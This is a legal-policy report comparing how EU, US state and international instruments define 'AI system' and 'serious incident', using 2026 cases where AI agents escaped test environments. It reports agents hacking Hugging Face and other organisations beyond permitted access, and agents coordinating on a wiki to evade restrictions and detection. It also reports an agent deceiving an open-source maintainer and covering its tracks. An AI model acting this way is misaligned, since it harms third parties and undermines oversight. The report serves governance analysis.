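# How legal definitions of "AI system" and "serious incident" shape what gets regulated

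## How a definition decides what a law covers

A legal definition sets what a term in a statute refers to, and so determines the scope of every duty that uses the term. In laws on artificial intelligence (AI), the most important terms include "AI system", "frontier model" and "serious incident". For example, a law may require a company to report a serious incident involving an AI system to the government within days. If the event does not meet the definition of a serious incident, or the technology does not meet the definition of an AI system, that law does not require a report, however much alarm the event caused.

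*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) observes that databases with different definitions of an incident contain different events, and that in a statute the definition also determines who has which duties. The paper compares the law of the European Union, California and New York and finds that each defines a narrower, more serious kind of event rather than the plain word "incident". This mattered in practice in 2026, when AI agents being tested reached external computer systems and it was unclear which reporting duties, if any, applied.

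### The instruments

The EU's AI Act is the broadest of the laws. It covers many kinds of AI systems and, under separate rules, general-purpose AI models, its term for models that can do a wide range of tasks and go into many products. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026), and took effect three days later. It postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, which are those in uses or products that the Act lists. The delay is 16 months for the uses and 12 months for the products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The amendment left the definitions almost unchanged. The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* differs from the European Commission's pre-amendment *Article 3* only in a longer entry for "safety component"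 and two new entries on company size.

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, drew up the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, the first legally binding international treaty on AI. The convention is not yet in force because five signatories must ratify it, including at least three Council of Europe member states. In October 2026, the treaty record in the Dutch government's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* showed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU, which is not a member state. When the EU ratified, it declared that it would apply the convention to private companies through the AI Act.

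In the United States, three states have passed laws on frontier models, meaning models trained with more than a set amount of computation. The first was California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to follow California's terms, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) reports that Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day, though many of its duties don't apply until 2028. As of early December 2026, only California's law, of the three, has a reporting duty in force.

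The definitions of the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy economies, are not legally binding, but they matter as a model for others. Its 2024 definition of an "AI incident" covers four kinds of harm that closely match the four in the AI Act's definition of a "serious incident". The OECD also uses its own definition in its common reporting framework, which it intended as a global benchmark.

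### From term to duty

A reporting law works only if five elements are present together: a defined term that identifies the technology or event, a scope rule that limits where and to whom the law applies, a required act, a person who must perform it, and an authority that receives the result.

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's copy of the enacted text, uses a chain of definitions to determine which incidents developers must report. An "artificial intelligence model" is a "foundation model" if its developer trained it on broad data, designed it for general output, and can adapt it to many distinct tasks. A foundation model is also a "frontier model" if its training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and whoever trained it is a "frontier developer". Four kinds of event involving a frontier model count as a "critical safety incident". The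 frontier developer must report such an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it.

If the training had instead taken 9 × 10²⁵ operations, a tenth below the threshold, the company would have no duty to report, even if the injuries and every other fact were the same. If it had another model above the threshold, the statute would leave it "encouraged, but not required" to report. If it had never begun training a model that large, it would not be a frontier developer, and even the encouragement would not apply.

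A law's scope rules can also exclude an incident. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies only to frontier models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York State, and it exempts academic AI research by accredited colleges and universities there. If the same accident happened with the same model in a New York university laboratory doing such research, no one would owe a report under the act. The AI Act has a wider geographic scope and covers a developer based in California once it places a model on the EU market.

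A law's coverage arguably also depends on its penalty. New York's law and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* require every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents. But both attach the civil penalty for failing to report only to a "large frontier developer", one whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A developer with $400 million in combined revenue that conceals such an incident breaks the law in both states, but on the face of the text neither attorney general can fine it for failing to report.

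The table compares the reporting chains, two of which come from the AI Act. Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, and Article 55 covers general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable models.

| Law | Event | Who reports | To whom | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | serious incident | provider of a high-risk AI system | national market surveillance authority, in some cases the AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
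| EU AI Act, Article 55 | serious incident | provider of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | without undue delay |
| California SB 53 | critical safety incident | frontier developer | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | critical safety incident | frontier developer | an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
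| Illinois SB 315 | critical safety incident | frontier developer | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General | 72 hours |

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. Its place in the Article 73 row is new. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* explains that, since the July amendment, providers of high-risk systems under the office's exclusive competence report to it directly.

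### Models, systems and agents

An AI model is the trained component, in practice a very large set of numbers (the "weights") that turns inputs into outputs when run. An AI system is usually a model plus the interface, tools and other software that make it usable. A chatbot, for example, is a system built around a language model. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools, such as by running commands on a computer or filling in forms on a website.

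The distinction between a model and a system matters because things can go wrong at either level. If thieves copy the weights, the incident involves the model. If an agent deletes a customer's database, the system does the damage, and the cause may be the model, the permissions someone gave the agent, or the software between the two.

Article 3 of the AI Act defines "AI system", "general-purpose AI model" and "general-purpose AI system", which is a system built on such a model. It does not define "AI agent", or "AI model" without the qualifier "general-purpose". The Act covers an agent only if the agent is an AI system or contains a general-purpose AI model. The American laws define their scope by model, but their terms do not match the EU's exactly. California defines an "artificial intelligence model" as a kind of "machine-based system", in words close to the EU's definition of an AI system,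 so anyone comparing the two laws has to check what each term covers.

### Providers and deployers

The AI Act divides responsibility mainly between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes.

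A laboratory that sells access to its language model is the provider of the model. A software firm that builds a recruitment tool on that model is the provider of the system, and a bank that screens applicants with the tool is the deployer. One company can hold all three roles, as when a laboratory builds a coding assistant on its own model, sells the assistant and also gives it to its own engineers.

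To count as a provider, a company must both develop something and take a step towards bringing it to market or into use, so one that has trained a model but not yet released it may not be a provider of that model. Under the state laws, by contrast, a person becomes a frontier developer by training a frontier model, or starting to, whether or not anyone outside the company ever uses it. California also requires incident reports to state whether the incident was associated with internal use.

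"Deploy" has different meanings in the two bodies of law. In the three state laws, it means making a frontier model available to a third party, so the deployer is the laboratory, whereas in the EU it is the bank. The state laws' "deployment" is closer to the AI Act's "placing on the market". The bank has no reporting duty under the state laws.

### Definitions inside definitions

Most of these terms depend on other defined terms. Lawyers call this cross-reference. It saves repetition, but nobody can correctly understand a duty by reading only the article that contains it. The Illinois act even relies on a different law, the state's Digital Voice and Likeness Protection Act, to define "artificial intelligence."

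The AI Act's rule for the most capable models is one example. Suppose a developer has released a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk in the EU.

1. Article 55 obliges the developer, as the model's provider, to report serious incidents.
2. Under Article 3, a serious incident occurs when an AI system has an incident or malfunctions and this causes one of four kinds of harm, even if only indirectly.
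3. Article 3 defines an AI system, in turn, as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs.

The duty attaches to a model, but the event has to involve an AI system. Often this makes no difference. If the developer's own chatbot causes the harm, the chatbot is an AI system that contains the developer's model, so both conditions are met. The duty is harder to apply if the harm comes from another company's agent built on the same model, because the developer did not build that system and may not be able to observe it. Theft of the model's weights is harder still. The thieves have copied a file, and it is unclear whether any AI system has had an "incident", a word the Act leaves undefined. The three state laws avoid this problem by listing unauthorised access to the weights as a critical safety incident, but only where death or bodily injury results.

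Exceptions in a definition also apply wherever the law uses the defined term. The definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. That exception therefore applies to every duty that uses the term, including those in Article 55, which does not mention it.

### Omission, dispute and deliberate limits

When an event escapes a duty, there are three possible reasons, and they call for different remedies.

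Sometimes a definition omits an event, and only an amendment can add it. As Sidhu and colleagues point out, the AI Act's definition of "serious incident" requires harm that has actually happened, so it excludes a near miss (an event that could have caused the listed harm but did not). California's list has one entry that requires no harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to defeat monitoring, provided this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

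Sometimes the words support more than one reading. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a product reaches the market, but this exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions". Suppose a developer tests an agent in a closed environment, and the agent gets out and acts on a stranger's server. This could count as a real-world test because it affected an outside system, or as a laboratory test that went wrong because the developer never set out to test anything outside. Commission guidance could favour one reading, and a court could settle the matter, without any change to the text.

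Sometimes lawmakers excluded an event on purpose. The AI Act does not cover systems exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. In the findings that open SB 53, California's legislature explained that it limited the law to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and it acknowledged that their models might one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. Because such limits are deliberate, a critic has to persuade lawmakers that they struck the wrong balance, rather than point to a drafting error.

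It can be difficult to tell whether drafters left something out of a definition deliberately or by oversight. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident does not include near misses, for example, and the wording alone does not show why. Findings like California's help, and so do the parts of a law that its drafters marked for revision. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The requirement covers these terms, which set how big a model or company must be, but not "critical safety incident".

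## The 2026 incidents in which AI agents reached outside systems

In 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, acted on computer systems that belonged to outsiders. Five cases are good tests of the legal definitions because they differ in facts that can decide whether anyone must report the incident. The developer had already released the model in only some of the cases, and the harm ranges from stolen credentials to no demonstrated harm.

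| Case | When | Models | Known effect | First public account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July | an unreleased OpenAI model and the released GPT-5.6 Sol | agents took credentials and limited private data | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI, 21 July |
| Anthropic's tests | January, and from April | four Claude models, in pre-release tests | break-ins at several organisations; deleted records at one | Anthropic, 30 July; a fourth incident after 31 August |
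| German wiki | May and June | OpenAI agents, release status unclear | about 18,000 unauthorised posts | outside researchers, 4 September |
| RubyGems | May | OpenAI agents, release status unclear | disputed | outside researchers, 11 September |
| AISI's test | 25 to 28 July | Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, with some safeguards off | attempted attacks; no resulting harm found | AISI, 4 August |

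### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software, using puzzles in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden answer. Some agents got stuck, gained internet access that OpenAI had meant to deny them, and looked for answers on other companies' systems, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

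On 9 July an agent took control of part of a customer's application on Modal, an AI cloud platform, but found nothing useful there. By 12 July agents had administrator-level access to several clusters of Hugging Face servers. They ran code on dozens of servers, collected credentials for databases, code and messaging, and obtained what OpenAI calls "limited private data". They also exposed some private evaluation data by copying it into a public dataset on the site.

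Other services were less affected. In a July update to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents had entered four accounts on four further services. They used two of the accounts to support their activity and only read from the other two. The company's review also found that its models had entered a few accounts during other evaluations. Agents also targeted OpenAI's own network, and by 19 July they had administrator access to one of its research clusters. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

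The incident is a hard case for any duty that begins when a model reaches the market, because only some of the models involved had been released. An internal research model, which OpenAI never intended to release and deactivated after the incident, did most of the damage. But agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced one of the attacks and did the copying into the public dataset. GPT-5.6 Sol had been released and was available in Europe, as the trade association DIGITAL SME points out in *After an AI broke into Hugging Face*. However, the agents in the test ran without the safeguards that OpenAI's customers get.

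Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, published an account on 16 July and reported the matter to law enforcement, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI's security team received an alert on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI notified Hugging Face and went public on 21 July.

OpenAI had signs of trouble before those dates, which make its response look quick. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and agents reaching the internet when they should not have. OpenAI writes that the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant the May findings were. A duty to report near misses or losses of control might have begun in May, even though the Hugging Face breach had not happened yet.

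The outside review of the breach covers only part of this period. On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis the same day. OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That window includes the attack on Hugging Face but excludes the warning signs of May and June and most of the later intrusion into OpenAI's own network, so the public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's account of those events.

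### Claude's break-ins during tests

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records, starting on 23 July. By the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each, a Claude model was doing a "capture the flag" exercise, in which it has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a secret. Anthropic's instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the environment, built by the outside testing company Irregular, had a live connection, and Claude attacked real organisations.

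The three incidents did different kinds of damage:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that happened to share its name with the fictional target. Over four runs it extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Its written reasoning recognised in every run that the company was real, and it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in PyPI, the public registry for code in the Python language. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.
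- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's internet-facing application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

Anthropic notified Irregular and tried to notify the three organisations on 27 July. It reached two of them, neither of which had noticed anything, and was still trying to contact the third when it published its post on 30 July. In the post, Anthropic doesn't name the organisations or mention any report to a regulator.

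A later assessment by Anthropic (2026) added a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems. The July search had missed it, and Anthropic found it in August while gathering transcripts for METR. The assessment also reported that Opus 4.7 had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, which was worse than the July post had suggested. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else of similar severity. By that point it had notified everyone affected.

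In July the company described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude appeared to mistake the real internet for part of the exercise. It now thinks the models read the evidence in a biased way and pursued the task recklessly. In the Mythos 5 case, researchers reran the model from points in the transcript with stronger hints that the environment was real. The model mostly kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

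The account Anthropic published a week after starting its search missed one incident and, in the company's own later view, was wrong about the cause. This isn't a criticism of publishing early, but incident reports due within days will often have the same defects. If a law requires a company to judge the cause or severity before deciding whether to report, the company must make that judgement when it is least able to.

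All four incidents occurred in tests that Anthropic regularly runs before releasing a model. Anthropic has no plans to release the research model generally. METR has agreed to investigate the incidents over an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts from before or after they occurred, a broader period than it had access to at OpenAI.

About a week after Anthropic's post, OpenAI disclosed that a misconfiguration at Irregular had also let OpenAI's agents connect to the internet from the firm's environments, according to Country News' *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches*.

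### The German wiki

DSEwiki is a 25-year-old German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. OpenAI's agents had permission to read it but not to post. Starting in May, thousands of them posted anyway (*EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover*, The Brussels Times, 2026), leaving about 18,000 messages. *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (Benton, 2026) reports that the agents used the site to share answers and advice on getting around their restrictions and avoiding detection by humans.

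The harm is hard to measure. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that the agents overran someone else's website and defied the limits on their access, but that they stole nothing and no one has demonstrated measurable damage. If the episode is alarming because of the content of the messages, a definition that lists kinds of harm will tend not to cover it.

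A research group called the Nightingale Collective disclosed the wiki incident on Friday 4 September, and OpenAI confirmed it the next day. Reuters reported that the company's leadership had known for weeks, according to TNW's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. OpenAI responded that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment, and it promised a framework. As of 7 September, neither OpenAI nor the Commission had said publicly whether the agents ran on a released model.

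### RubyGems

On 11 September, independent security researchers published evidence that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and had tried, among other things, to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the alleged attempts to exploit flaws, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026).

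If OpenAI's account is correct, there may be nothing to report under any of the laws. The researchers say agents attempted an attack on a service that other programmers rely on for their code, though an attempt is not a completed harm. Public information isn't enough to establish which account is correct, which model was involved, or whether OpenAI had released it.

### The UK AI Security Institute's test

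AISI's case is unusual because AISI ran the agents but had not developed the models. It also deliberately gave the agents internet access to measure what they could do under realistic conditions, and disabled some of the developers' safeguards. It ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents went beyond the test and took 19 actions aimed at real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

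In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent messages and files to real people to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code.

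This is the clearest near miss of the five cases. None of the most serious attempts succeeded. A maintainer rejected the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it in an isolated environment. AISI found that some actions had limited effects in contained circumstances but identified no resulting real-world harm. It also acknowledged that in several instances harm was narrowly avoided, and that this depended on human vigilance rather than any technical barrier.

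AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July, three days after the first of these actions, and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. Later that day it briefed authorities including the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. It told GitHub, which hosted the project, before going public, and contacted other affected parties. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) dates the public report to 4 August.

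GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the market, but AISI notes that the configurations it tested are not commercially available. If one of the attempts had caused serious harm in the EU, AISI would have known the most about it. AISI is a British public body, and the duties in the AI Act fall mainly on the companies that provide the models.

### Reports to the authorities

Of the five cases, the Hugging Face breach has the clearest record of being reported under an AI law. Euractiv and *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) both say that OpenAI notified the AI Office.

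Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported the German wiki incident to the Commission. Asked about the wiki on 7 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said, "We have indeed received an incident report", as quoted by AFP in Deccan Chronicle's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026). Several outlets took him to mean a report on the wiki. TNW added that he would not say when OpenAI had sent it, which matters because the AI Act requires reports "without undue delay". Eleven days later, however, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident.

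The outlets on the first side were covering the same remarks, so their number is weaker evidence than it seems. The words AFP quotes don't identify the incident, so Regnier could have meant the Hugging Face report. That would reconcile the accounts, but no source confirms it. It seems likely, though unconfirmed, that a report on the wiki exists.

A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the RubyGems incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not submitted a formal incident report. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" fairly narrowly, which is plausible because the Act leaves room for argument about how serious an incident must be. But OpenAI also disputes the facts, so the lack of a report doesn't show whether it would report an attack that it accepted had taken place.

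California was the only US state whose reporting duty was already in force, and it is unclear whether OpenAI or Anthropic filed anything with the state's Office of Emergency Services. The companies may not have had to. Arnold and Llerena (2026) conclude in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the Hugging Face breach arguably fell outside California's definition of a critical safety incident, and they describe OpenAI's public summary of the breach as voluntary.

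### The Commission's inquiries

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models. All five cases happened before that date, though much of the information about them came out afterwards. The wiki case in particular brought political pressure to use the new power. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament who co-chairs its AI working group, told Benton that the AI Office should get access to models and evaluate them itself instead of relying on companies to report themselves.

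OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, confirmed in October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models. She did not name any company, but said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. The security questions include whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

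On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open that month or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bloomberg's sources said that the Commission had asked for more detail about the breaches and had asked whether they affected any organisations based in the EU. Each company could be fined up to 3% of its yearly sales.

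The same sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. A case on that theory would not depend on whether either company should have filed an incident report, but it would still have to overcome the Act's exemption for research, which some lawyers think covers this kind of testing. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

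## What counts as an AI system

An event can be a serious incident under the AI Act only if it involves an "AI system". The Act's definition of that term comes mostly from the OECD. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) compares definitions from more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and traces most of them to the OECD. The OECD's wording draws heavily on a university textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*.

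### How the wording developed

The OECD's first definition of an AI system, from May 2019, covered machine-based systems that could influence their surroundings by making predictions, recommendations or decisions for a set of "human-defined objectives", regardless of how the software worked.

The European Commission borrowed much of this sentence for its proposed AI Act in 2021, but added that software counted as AI only if its developers had used a technique listed in an annex. The annex covered machine learning; logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as expert systems; and statistical, search and optimisation methods. Such a list is useful because a company can check its software against it.

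*An Assessment of the AI Regulation Proposed by the European Commission* (2021) argued that the list classed almost all software as AI, because so much software uses statistics or optimisation. According to Poretschkin and Naeven's *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026), other scholars worried that a list would miss techniques not yet invented and that lawmakers could not update it fast enough.

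During the negotiations, the EU's member states proposed replacing the annex with two recitals, the explanatory passages that precede an EU law's articles. The recitals still named logistic regression, a common statistical method, as a form of machine learning, but the final Act doesn't mention it. Lawmakers may have wanted to exclude such methods, or they may have just stopped naming techniques, so the drafting history doesn't settle the later dispute about whether statistical methods count as AI.

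The OECD revised its definition on 8 November 2023, partly to align it with laws then under negotiation in the EU and elsewhere. The revision introduced the verb "infers", which both the AI Act and the Council of Europe convention adopted in 2024. The Council of Europe (2024) writes in its explanatory report on the convention that it took the OECD's text to harmonise terminology between countries.

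### The wordings side by side

| Element | OECD, 2019 | OECD, 2023 | AI Act, Article 3(1) | Convention, Article 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-based | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Autonomy | "designed to operate with varying levels" | systems "vary in their levels" | "designed to operate with varying levels" | systems "vary in their levels" |
| Adaptiveness after deployment | not mentioned | systems vary in it | a system "may exhibit" it | systems vary in it |
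| Objectives | "human-defined" | "explicit or implicit" | "explicit or implicit" | "explicit or implicit" |
| Inference | not mentioned | "infers" how to generate outputs | "infers" how to generate outputs | "infers" how to generate outputs |
| Outputs | predictions, recommendations, decisions | the same, plus content | the same, plus content | the same, plus content |
| Environments | "real or virtual" | "can influence physical or virtual" | "can influence physical or virtual" | "may influence physical or virtual" |

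The seven elements follow the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025). The Commission approved a draft on 6 February 2025 and adopted the final text on 29 July. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Four of the elements exclude very little. "Machine-based" covers any combination of hardware and software, and the Commission includes quantum computers and biological systems that compute. Adaptiveness, meaning that a system continues to learn while in use, is optional because of the word "may", so a language model whose weights stay fixed after release still qualifies. The list of outputs begins with "such as", so it is not exhaustive, and the OECD added "content" to make clear that the definition includes generative AI. A system only has to be capable of influencing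 an environment, which can be virtual, so an agent confined to a simulated network meets this condition.

The change to the wording on objectives matters more for frontier AI. Under the 2019 wording, a developer could have argued that an agent pursuing an aim nobody gave it had no "human-defined" objective. The OECD explained the revision with the example of ChatGPT, whose developers do not program its objectives explicitly. It acquires them partly by imitating human text and partly from human feedback during training. The Commission adds that an implicit objective may be apparent only from a system's behaviour and can differ from the purpose the provider intended. The OpenAI agents that posted on a German wiki without permission were therefore AI systems whether or not anyone had given them a reason to post.

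The current texts differ most on autonomy. The OECD and the Council of Europe mention it in a separate sentence, as something that varies between systems. The EU made it part of the definition and kept the OECD's 2019 phrase, which the OECD had dropped because readers might think it described one system whose autonomy changes over time. The Commission treats autonomy as a necessary condition, while in the other two texts it is arguably just an observation. This difference probably never changes whether a system counts as AI, because the Commission excludes only systems that people operate entirely by hand, and it is hard to see how such a system could infer anything. A program that waits for someone to type in data still has enough autonomy if it works out the output itself.

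The convention's "may influence" also seems to have the same effect as the Act's "can influence". Differences in interpretation are more likely to matter. The Council of Europe writes in the convention's explanatory report that countries can specify the definition further in their own law, but "without limiting its scope". In its guidelines, the Commission excludes some systems even though it accepts that they can infer. These would arguably be AI systems under the convention but not under the Act as the Commission reads it. But the explanatory report isn't an authoritative interpretation either, and the excluded systems are simple, so the discrepancy doesn't exempt any frontier model.

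### The Commission's line for simple software

The Commission regards inference as the condition that distinguishes AI from other software. Recital 12 of the Act gives inference two meanings: the process of obtaining outputs, which happens mostly when the system is in use, and the ability to derive a model or algorithm from data, which happens mostly during development. Machine learning qualifies, as do logic- and knowledge-based approaches, but software that only follows rules written by people does not.

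The Commission's guidelines place four groups of systems outside the definition:

- systems that speed up or approximate established optimisation methods, such as a machine-learning component that makes a weather simulation run faster (the guidelines mention linear and logistic regression here)
- basic data processing, such as database searches, standard spreadsheets and sales dashboards
- classical heuristics, such as a chess program that searches ahead and scores each position with a formula its programmers wrote
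- simple prediction, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average

Some of these exclusions depend on tests that the Act does not contain. A simple prediction system is excluded if a basic statistical rule could perform as well, even if the system technically uses machine learning. For optimisation systems, many years of established use is one indication that a system is excluded, so a technique that is covered now could later fall outside the definition partly because of its age.

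The Commission has also brought back part of the 2021 annex. It explains logic- and knowledge-based approaches by repeating the annex's examples almost word for word and adding search and optimisation methods. This is hard to reconcile with the exclusion of the chess program, which works by searching.

Expert systems are difficult to classify for a similar reason. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024), which predates the guidelines, classifies software by whether it infers how to decide. A compiler, which translates a programmer's code into a form a computer can run, is not AI under this test, however complex its logic. A system that decides asylum cases by applying rules people wrote is not AI either, but one that infers how to decide them is. The Commission, however, counts early medical expert systems as AI, although they also draw conclusions from knowledge that human experts encoded.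 An asylum system built in the same way might or might not count as AI.

### Inference and ordinary statistics

The most detailed criticism concerns regression, a standard way of fitting a formula to data. Poretschkin and Naeven point out that the guidelines appear to contradict the Act. Under recital 12, the capacity to infer goes beyond basic data processing, but according to the guidelines, regression models have that capacity without going beyond basic data processing. The guidelines' reference to optimisation doesn't help much. Fitting a regression is an optimisation problem, but so is training any other machine-learning model, and people don't generally use regressions to make optimisation faster.

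Poretschkin and Naeven propose a scale that measures how much of a system's logic comes from data rather than from its designers.

| Level | What the data determine | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | hand-written rules |
| 1 | the numbers in a fixed formula | linear and logistic regression |
| 2 | a choice between options set in advance | regression with automatic selection of variables |
| 3 | the structure of the rule | decision trees |
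| 4 | the features the system uses to represent its input | deep neural networks, including large language models |

The Act's wording allows two readings. If the guidelines exclude regression in general, the threshold is somewhere above level 1, and it is uncertain whether level 2 meets it. If estimating numbers from data already counts as deriving a model, the threshold is level 1.

To see what difference this makes, the researchers built two credit scorecards from a public dataset of 150,000 borrowers. For the first, an algorithm divided each variable, such as monthly income, into bands and selected the variables to use. For the second, people did both by hand. Both scorecards then used logistic regression to set the points. The first reached level 3 on the scale and the second only level 1, but they ranked borrowers by risk almost equally well. On a standard measure of ranking, where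 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the automated scorecard scored 0.8517 and the manual one 0.8502. For one variable, the number of past late payments, the two methods produced effectively the same bands.

Two applicants with the same history could therefore get nearly the same treatment from both scorecards, even though only one counts as AI. A lender could also avoid falling under the Act by having its staff do part of the development by hand.

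This case matters because the Act lists credit scoring of individuals as a high-risk use. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) confirm that a system must meet the general definition before it can be high-risk, but refer back to the 2025 guidelines for what that definition means. Lenders often use logistic regression, so excluding it would remove many of the systems that the credit-scoring entry seems meant to cover. That is a good argument for the lower threshold, but not a conclusive one, because some lenders use more complex models.

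In *EU – Guidance On "AI systems"*, the law firm Linklaters complains that the guidelines leave plenty of grey area but doubts that this matters much in practice. It expects that heavily regulated uses will often need sophisticated technology that is clearly AI. Credit scoring is an exception, but Linklaters seems to be right about frontier AI, since a large language model is at the top of the scale and qualifies wherever a court puts the threshold.

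### Two American definitions that use other tests

Some official definitions do not depend on inference. Section 238(g) of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019, as quoted in *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019), compares machines with people. One entry covers artificial systems that solve tasks requiring "human-like perception, cognition, planning, learning, communication, or physical action". Another covers systems designed to think or act like a human, and gives neural networks as an example. A third includes "an intelligent software agent" that achieves goals by perceiving, planning and acting.

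The American text also draws heavily on Russell and Norvig's textbook, so two quite different legal tests have a common source. The American definition clearly covers agents, but its comparison with humans makes other cases unclear. Whether predicting loan defaults requires human-like cognition, for example, depends on whether one compares the system to a loan officer or a calculator.

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since rescinded, defined "AI system" more broadly. According to Sun and colleagues, the term covered any software, hardware or tool that operated "in whole or in part using AI". A large accounting package with one small AI feature would qualify. The order's definition of an AI model referred to "computational, statistical, or machine-learning techniques", which makes it much easier to count a regression as one.

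Chatbots and language-model agents count as AI under all of these definitions. The choice between them mainly affects simple statistical software.

### A regression, a chatbot and a group of agents

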